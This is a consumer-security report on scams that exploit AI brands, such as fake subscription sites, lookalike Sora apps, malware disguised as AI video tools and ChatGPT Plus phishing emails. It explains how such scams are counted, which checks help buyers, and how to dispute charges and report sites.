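Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails that told people they would lose their ChatGPT Plus plan unless they updated their payment method within seven days. The link led to a form that collected card details, names and addresses. Like the September sites, this scheme relied on people's willingness to pay for AI, but it took their card numbers instead of selling them a plan.

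An older campaign used fake AI video tools to spread malware. Ion, Joven and Gupta (2025), in *Text-to-Malware*, traced more than 30 of its sites for Mandiant, Google's security firm. The sites had been active since mid-2024 and copied video generators such as Luma AI and Kling AI. A visitor typed a description of a video and watched a loading bar. Whatever the description, the file they then downloaded was malware made to look like the finished video. The campaign took logins, browser cookies, card data and Facebook information.

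Mandiant's case shows that offering a trial doesn't make a site safe, although the lack of one was among the complaints about the September sites. The fake video tools seemed to offer a trial, which was how the malware arrived.

| Case | Lure | Login method | What the operator takes | How a victim would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 network | AI tools and other software, some under known names | Real Google sign-in | Subscription fees, and any files people upload | A price list appears where the tool should be |
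| HappyHorse sites | A top-ranked model with no known owner | Unknown | Unknown | Alibaba's statement that it had no site |
| Sora 2 apps | A new app that most countries couldn't get | None reported | In-app payments | The developer's name isn't OpenAI |
| nanobanana.ai | The nickname of a Google model | An account on the site, method unknown | Payments for credits | The disclaimer, from September 2025, or Google's own list of places to use the model |
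| Fake ChatGPT download | A desktop app | None, though the Mac malware asks for the computer's password | Passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency | The page isn't on OpenAI's domain |
| False browser windows | Advertising tools for AI chatbots | A drawn copy of a Google, Meta, TikTok or Okta login | Passwords and security codes | The "window" can't move outside the page |
| ChatGPT Plus emails | A warning about an expiring plan | None reported | Card and personal details | ChatGPT's own billing page shows no problem |
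| Fake AI video tools | Free video generation | None reported | Logins, cookies, card and Facebook data | The "video" is a program |

A victim of one of the thefts may learn of it from a strange login or an unknown card charge, but a customer of nanobanana.ai could use the site happily for months without learning who ran it. This difference affects every attempt to count such cases.

### How researchers count AI-branded scams

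Researchers have published plenty of figures for 2025 and 2026, and each depends on what the people counting were able to see. (The totals from Gen and Netcraft in an earlier section are a separate matter, because they cover scam sites built *with* AI, whatever brand those sites copy.)

**Sandbox analyses.** ANY.RUN runs a sandbox, an isolated computer on which people can safely open suspicious files or links. It linked 1,258 public analyses to fake AI campaigns, according to The Hacker News' *Fake AI Attacks Spread Across US Companies* (2026). Sultan's *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (2026) describes some of these campaigns, including fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads that stole company logins. The count could include the same file several times if several people submitted it, and it excludes victims who suspected nothing and so submitted nothing.

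In February 2026, the security company LayerX identified 32 Chrome extensions that imitated ChatGPT, Gemini and other AI tools. People had installed them about 260,000 times before the extensions left Google's store, according to SC Media's *‘AiFrame’ browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions*. The install count is closer to a number of victims, although one person with two computers could be counted twice.

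Trend Micro's *Claude.ai shared chat abused in malvertising* describes search ads that impersonated at least six AI and developer brands and led people to run harmful commands on their own computers. The campaign used 106 hostnames in seven weeks and had more than 2,000 victims, according to Securitricks' *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* (2026). A hostname is the name of one machine or site on the internet, and a domain's owner can create new ones for free. One campaign can therefore use many hostnames, so a count of them is a poor measure of how many scams there are.

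The ChatGPT Plus campaign sent up to 100,000 emails in a day, by Microsoft's count, and 4,500 in the batch of 5 May 2026. These numbers measure the senders' effort, not how many people typed in a card number.

Ion and colleagues added up the audience of more than 120 malicious advertisements and got 2.3 million users in the EU. This is an estimate of how many accounts saw an advertisement at least once, and they warn that it is not the number of victims.

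Pillar Security's *AI coding tools under fire* lists known campaigns by brand, with ChatGPT first. It has separate entries for Luma AI, Kling AI and Canva's Dream Lab, but all three appear to be the one campaign that Mandiant described, so a count by brand would include that campaign three times.

It is also unclear what counts as an "AI-branded" scam. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* includes attacks that use an AI name only as bait, such as a fake Microsoft Copilot document that led to a login trap. Nobody in that case thought they were getting an AI tool or subscribing to one.

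### Why none of this gives a rate

To estimate what share of paid AI subscriptions are deceptive, a researcher would need to know how many deceptive plans people bought and how many plans they bought in total. None of the counts includes either number.

The September sites would be missing from most of these counts because security companies usually find bad sites through malware or fake password forms, and Dasic found neither. A sandbox that opened the imitation GPT-6 Astra site would have recorded a genuine Google login and a price list. The same is probably true of nanobanana.ai.

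Searching for brand names instead would also catch sellers that don't pretend to be the source of the models they offer. Aruco mentions Higgsfield and GlobalGPT, which say they offer Google's image model through its API. Telling such sellers from deceptive ones requires reading how each site presents itself, buying a plan, and testing what comes back.

Complaints are also a poor guide. Jaren_Horsley, one buyer, lost paid credits and felt robbed, but blamed Google. In a survey of fraud victims, this buyer might not have appeared, or might have named the wrong company.

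The closest thing to a rate is for app stores, because outsiders can estimate their downloads. Nobody has comparable figures for websites. Appfigures counted 80,000 downloads of Sora lookalikes after the launch, and OpenAI reported more than a million for the real app. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, about 7% of "Sora" downloads were lookalikes. That seems high for a store that checks every app before listing it. But most people who downloaded a lookalike probably paid nothing, and the real app wasn't available in most countries.

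It is also hard to tell what proportion of launches attract this kind of selling. The HappyHorse, Sora 2 and Nano Banana cases are known because someone noticed the copies and wrote about them. There would be no such article about a launch that nobody exploited or one whose imitators went unnoticed.

For a fairer test, researchers could select the next ten AI models that companies announce, before they launch, and search for each name every day for a month. They would then buy the cheapest plan from every seller and check which model, if any, it provided. Twenty purchases at $89, the price the imitation GPT-6 Astra site charged, would cost $1,780.

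## What does a buyer risk, and which checks and remedies work?

A buyer risks recurring charges, later scams sent to their email address, and losing control of any file they upload. The most useful check is to search separately for the official product, and the most useful remedy is to dispute the charge quickly with the card issuer. Google's consent screen may not reveal a fake, since the one for the imitation GPT-6 Astra site showed exactly the name a buyer would expect.

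### Money

A buyer may lose more than the first payment. Monthly plans normally renew until the customer cancels, so someone who signed up on the imitation site for $89 a month and forgot about it would have paid $1,068 after a year. An $89 charge is easy to overlook, especially if the merchant's name on the statement looks right.

When an ordinary company refuses a refund, the customer can take it to a small claims court, but that requires a name and an address. Markovic notes that the lack of these details could make a refund or a dispute difficult. A card payment partly solves this problem, because the buyer's bank can reclaim the money without the buyer having to find the seller. Someone who paid in cryptocurrency has much less to fall back on. (It isn't clear which payment methods the sites accepted.)

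It is also unclear whether the sellers got card numbers. Kits like this one usually leave the checkout to a payment company, which shows the seller only the last few digits. A seller could write a checkout page that copies the whole number, but neither Dasic nor Markovic reports one.

The trade body UK Finance put British losses to purchase scams at a record £118.1 million in 2025. The consumer organisation Which? reports this figure in *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* and describes these scams as purchases where the buyer receives nothing or something very different from what they expected.

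None of that money is known to have gone to the September sites. The total covers every kind of product, and the year it describes ended almost nine months before Malwarebytes' report. UK Finance has traditionally counted purchase scams as a type of bank transfer fraud, and if it did so here, the total would leave out subscriptions paid by card. The figure shows that people often pay for things that never arrive, but it can't be used to estimate losses on AI subscriptions.

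### Name, email address and picture

The details Google passes on at sign-in don't let the site log in to the Google account, so a buyer who typed the password on Google's real page doesn't need to change it.

These details are more useful for writing to the buyer later. Recorded Future says purchase scams cause an immediate loss and also steal data that criminals can use in further fraud. Which? similarly warns that dodgy online shops learn their customers' contact details and shopping habits.

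Suppose Ana Lind, the invented student from an earlier section, buys the $89 plan. A month later she gets an email that uses her name, lists the correct plan and price, and says her last payment failed. The fake ChatGPT Plus warnings that Microsoft described went out in bulk, presumably to many people who had never paid for ChatGPT. A seller with a customer list could instead target people who have already paid once. There is no evidence that the operators of the September sites did this or sold their lists.

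A visitor can limit this risk by using a second Google account to try unfamiliar services. The second account won't protect the money, but later messages will arrive in a mailbox where the visitor expects them.

### Uploaded files

The risk from uploads is harder to limit because a file can contain anything. An employment contract may include a home address, a salary and a signature. A recorded meeting may include people who never agreed to share their voices with a stranger. Some tools can copy a voice from a short recording, as VoicesCloning claimed to do, and people can't change their voice the way they can change a stolen password.

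The kit includes file storage, so a site could keep uploaded files even if it had no tool to process them. It is unclear what happened to files uploaded to the September sites.

Files and messages can also leak by accident. Early in 2026, a security researcher found that Chat & Ask AI, an app that sells access to other companies' models, had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, as 404 Media reported. A wrong setting in Firebase, a Google service that many developers use to store app data, let outsiders register as users and read other people's chats, some of which were about suicide.

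Codeway, the company behind that app, was easy to identify and fixed the setting within hours of hearing about it. A researcher who found the same mistake on one of the September sites might have only a webmail address to write to, and nobody would have to answer.

Knowing who runs a service doesn't guarantee that chats stay private. Malwarebytes has reported that people could find shared Claude chats through Google. But a known company at least has a reputation to lose and an address for complaints.

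### Testing the recommended checks

Markovic passes on Malwarebytes' advice that visitors should confirm that the web address matches the product, compare the consent screen with the brand on the site, search for the product separately, and not rely on the seller's own ratings and testimonials. The imitation GPT-6 Astra site is a good test of each recommendation.

**The web address** would have exposed it to a visitor who knew that OpenAI makes the model and sells it through chatgpt.com. The address has to match the company that makes the product. Checking the address could mislead a visitor who didn't know the company, because one such as gpt6astra-pro.example (invented) matches the product's name more obviously than chatgpt.com does.

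The fake browser windows described in the previous section can defeat this check, because only the address bar at the top of the real browser shows the true address. WinFuture's *Kriminelle fälschen jetzt komplette Browser im Browserfenster* (2026) reports that the criminals behind the fake windows have also copied Perplexity.

Checking that the address is real isn't always enough. In *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), Azerbaijan's computer emergency team describes how people who searched for ChatGPT and clicked an ad landed on a page at the genuine chatgpt.com. The page was a shared conversation in which someone had put a false outage notice and instructions to download a desktop app that was malware.

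**The name on the consent screen** would have reassured the visitor, because it was the same false name as on the site.

The contact address behind that name is a better clue, because a free webmail address would be a strong reason to leave a site that claims to be OpenAI's. It isn't known whether this site had one.

**A separate search** would probably have worked best. It leads to OpenAI's own pages, which offer no separate "GPT-6 Astra" subscription.

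It is safer to skip the ads above the search results, because the malware campaign on chatgpt.com began with Google ads. Apple approved the Sora lookalikes, so the developer's name is a better check on an app than its presence in the App Store.

**Ignoring the ratings** removes a bad reason to pay, but it doesn't show whether a site is fake. A suspicious visitor can also search for the reviewers' photographs. The consumer group Which? did this with one shop and found the same pictures elsewhere under different names.

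#### What helps with an unfamiliar brand

Most of these checks require a real product to compare the site with. Astra AI, the study site, may own its name and address, so both would match whether or not the service worked.

The separate search still helps, but the visitor has to interpret a lack of results. An app that a student launched last week won't have any reviews yet. A service with 12 million students should have generated complaints, news articles and forum posts, so if a search finds none, the claim of 12 million students is very hard to believe.

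Buyers can usefully add the domain's age to Malwarebytes' list of checks, since free lookup services show when a domain was registered. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reproduces a chatbot's advice on judging websites that includes this check. All but one of the sites in the Which? investigation were less than a year old. A new domain is normal for a new product, but not for one with millions of users. An old domain is weaker evidence that a site is genuine, because anyone can buy an address that its previous owner gave up.

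| Check | Imitation GPT-6 Astra site | Unfamiliar brand such as Astra AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the address with the maker's | Exposes it | No help |
| Compare the name on the consent screen | False reassurance | No help |
| Look at the contact address there | Exposes it if it is free webmail | Suspicious if the site claims to be large |
| Search for the product separately | Exposes it | Suspicious if big claims have left no trace |
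| Ignore ratings on the site | Removes a bad reason to pay | Same |
| Look up the domain's age | Weak warning, as the model is new too | Strong warning if the site claims millions of users |
| Look for a company name and address | Suspicious if missing | Same, and worth checking if present |

No quick check can show that an unfamiliar brand is honest. Someone who still wants to try one can limit the damage by paying by card for a single month, cancelling the renewal straight away, and uploading only a file they wouldn't mind seeing published.

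### Why the padlock proves only encryption

The padlock means that the browser is using HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, which is a small file that ties an encryption key to a web address. The process is roughly this:

1. The site's owner asks a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates, for one covering the address.
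2. The authority tests whether the applicant controls the address, for instance by asking for a particular file to appear there.
3. The authority issues the certificate, often within minutes and free of charge.
4. When a visitor arrives, the browser checks that the certificate fits the address. The browser and the site then agree on keys and encrypt what they send each other.

Encryption stops someone on the same café Wi-Fi from reading a card number on its way to the site. The site has to decrypt the number to use it, so encryption doesn't protect the buyer from a dishonest seller.

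The test in step 2 checks only whether someone controls the address. The owner of gpt6astra-pro.example would pass because they do control it. The chatbot answer in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* gives a similar example, a misspelt Amazon address that a criminal registered ten minutes earlier. For some certificates, the issuer also checks the company's registration, but the main browsers no longer display this prominently.

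*Why Johnny can't rely on anti-phishing educational interventions to protect himself* (2020) cites an industry survey in which more than 80% of non-technical users wrongly took a green lock to mean that a site was legitimate or safe. The paper also found 3,231 phishing addresses in its own data that used HTTPS, and the practice became more common over the years.

That survey is old, and Google has since replaced the lock in Chrome with a settings icon. It made the change in 2023, and said that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research understood precisely what the lock meant. A Chrome user who looked for a padlock on one of the September sites might not have found one.

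*'SSL?! What on earth is that?'* (2024), a smaller and more recent study, suggests that people don't necessarily turn to better clues. It tested 30 adults and older adults on smartphone browsing. None of them identified the fake website, although they said they knew the websites well. One participant looked for HTTPS but didn't usually examine the address. Another considered the lock useless and judged sites by their appearance, which would work poorly against professionally designed templates that cost $2 each. Thirty people are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

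### Do people read the login screens?

People seem to understand permission requests when a researcher asks about them, but they choose how to log in mostly for convenience and rarely review what they approved. The studies below measured decisions about data privacy, and none tested whether people notice a false application name or click it to see the contact address.

The most recent is a survey in *OAuthHub* (2026), a paper about a tool that narrows the data an application can get. The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States and excluded four who failed an attention check. Each person considered requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability, and saw either the usual broad request or a narrower one.

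Between 91% and 97% of participants understood that the broad requests would give the app full access to the data, and more than 40% leaned towards refusing them. With the narrower request, the share who leaned towards refusing Zoom fell from 42.5% to 12%. People may pay less attention in real life than in the study, according to the paper.

These results offer less reassurance about the September sites than they seem to, because those sites asked only for a name, an email address and a picture. Someone who sensibly refuses broad requests and accepts narrow ones would have accepted theirs.

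In *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions* (2023), Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot studied how people choose a login option, the step before the consent screen. In January and February 2023, they showed each of 200 people in the US and Canada the login options of one of four well-known websites. Of the 200, 110 chose to log in through Google, Facebook or Apple, including 89 who chose Google. The most common reasons were convenience and habit.

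The researchers then showed what data each option would share, and 56 people (28%) changed their choice, 48 of them to an option that shared less. The New York Times is the closest comparison to the September sites, because its Google login asked for the same three details. Of the 50 people who saw that site, 24 first chose Google or Facebook, and the number fell to 15 after they saw the comparison. Fourteen ended up choosing an Apple option that hides the user's real name and email address.

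So clear information does change some decisions. But the participants chose from screenshots for a small payment, and they had no reason to doubt that the New York Times was real. If the imitation GPT-6 Astra site had offered Apple sign-in, a person who switched to it would have protected their email address but still reached the same price list.

The best evidence about what people do afterwards is an older study, *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021). It surveyed 432 Google users in spring 2021. Of these, 214 returned for a second survey and installed a browser extension that read the list of sites and apps linked to their accounts.

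Nineteen of the returning participants had said they had never used Google sign-in or weren't sure, but according to the list, 16 of them had. Participants with at least one linked site had 13 on average. Among them, 58% said they rarely reviewed the list and 20% said they never did. After seeing the list, though, almost all participants wanted a reminder at least once a year.

Some participants also trusted a site because Google was involved. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google." Balash and colleagues counted only about a dozen such answers, too few to show that the belief is common. But this mistake would help the September sites, and the answers give some support to Markovic's claim that the real login screen is what makes those sites convincing.

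The same participants worried more about apps seeing their personal information than about apps that could change their calendar or email, though the second kind is generally more dangerous to a Google account. People who worried about the September sites' request were right to hesitate, but the larger risk came on the next page, where the site asked for money.

### What to do after paying

The order matters, because the site may disappear and some deadlines are short.

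1. **Save evidence.** Take screenshots of the web address, the product claims, the plan and the account area, and keep the receipt. If logging in leads only to a price list, record that too, since the seller may use the login as proof that the buyer received the service.
2. **Cancel on the site** and save the confirmation. If there is no cancel button, send an email and keep a copy.
3. **Call the card issuer**, using the number on the card. Ask it to block future payments to this merchant as well as to dispute the past ones. A replacement card may not stop the charges, because card networks can pass the new number to merchants with recurring payments.
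4. **Remove the site's access** in the Google account.
5. **Report the site.**

#### Disputing the payment

A *chargeback* is the reversal of a card payment by the buyer's bank after a dispute. It follows the card networks' rules, and the merchant can contest it. Some buyers also have legal rights against their card company, and those rights have different deadlines.

| Route | Who can use it | Usual time limit |
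|---|---|---|
| Chargeback under Visa or Mastercard rules | Debit and credit card holders | 120 days from the payment or from the date the service was due |
| Billing-error dispute under US law | US credit card holders | 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement with the charge |
| Section 75 claim under UK law | UK credit card holders, for prices above £100 and up to £30,000 | Six years, or five in Scotland |

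Banks can have their own procedures, so it is safest to call the day the buyer notices the problem. With a monthly plan, each payment generally has its own dispute deadline. Someone who discovers six charges of $89, the first six months old, may be in time to reverse only the last three or four, recovering $267 to $356 of the $534.

Section 75 makes the card company jointly responsible with the seller, but the $89 plan may fall below its price threshold. At an assumed $1.35 to the pound, that plan costs about £66 a month and the $169 plan about £125. If the card company treats each month as a separate purchase, only the $169 plan qualifies. Paying through an intermediary such as PayPal can also complicate a claim.

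A buyer who disputes a payment should give the true reason, because a false claim gives the bank grounds to refuse. A buyer who typed in the card number and agreed to pay can't honestly call the first payment unauthorised. "Service not received" fits a site that delivered nothing. Payments taken after a cancellation are a separate dispute category.

A buyer who got a working model from a seller posing as OpenAI has the hardest case to make to their bank. The best argument is that the service wasn't as described, supported by a screenshot of the page where the seller used OpenAI's product name. The bank may still decide that a customer who used the model for three weeks got something for their money.

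#### Removing the site's Google access

Google account owners can delete a site's connection on the page that lists their connected apps and services. This is worth doing, but it does less than people might expect.

Deleting the connection ends the site's permission to get data from Google, but it doesn't cancel the subscription, because the payment company charges the card and Google has no part in that agreement. It also doesn't erase data the site already has. The site received the buyer's name, email address and picture at the first login and could copy them to its own records, and uploaded files never went through Google.

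Removing the connection comes after cancelling because the cancel button is probably behind the Google login. A buyer who removed the connection first would have to approve it again to reach the button.

A buyer can ask the seller to delete the remaining data, and people in the EU and the UK have a legal right to do so in many cases. But buyers have no practical way to check whether an anonymous operator has complied. It is better for them to assume that the data is permanently out of their control and to cancel or replace whatever an uploaded file exposed, such as an account number.

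#### Reporting, and the second scam

Which? advises British buyers to report the site to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, or, in Scotland, to call the police on 101. Americans can report it to the FTC. It is also worth telling Google, which can suspend the login, and the company whose name the site used, because only the trademark's owner can file a domain complaint.

Filing a report seldom gets a buyer's money back. Disputing the charge with the bank is more likely to, and it also hurts the seller, because a merchant with too many chargebacks can lose the account it uses to take payments.

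Buyers should be wary of anyone who contacts them about the loss. Which? warns particularly about callers who claim to be from the buyer's bank and ask for information or a money transfer. Others may offer to recover the payment for a fee. A caller who knows the plan, price and purchase date may have got those details from the seller.
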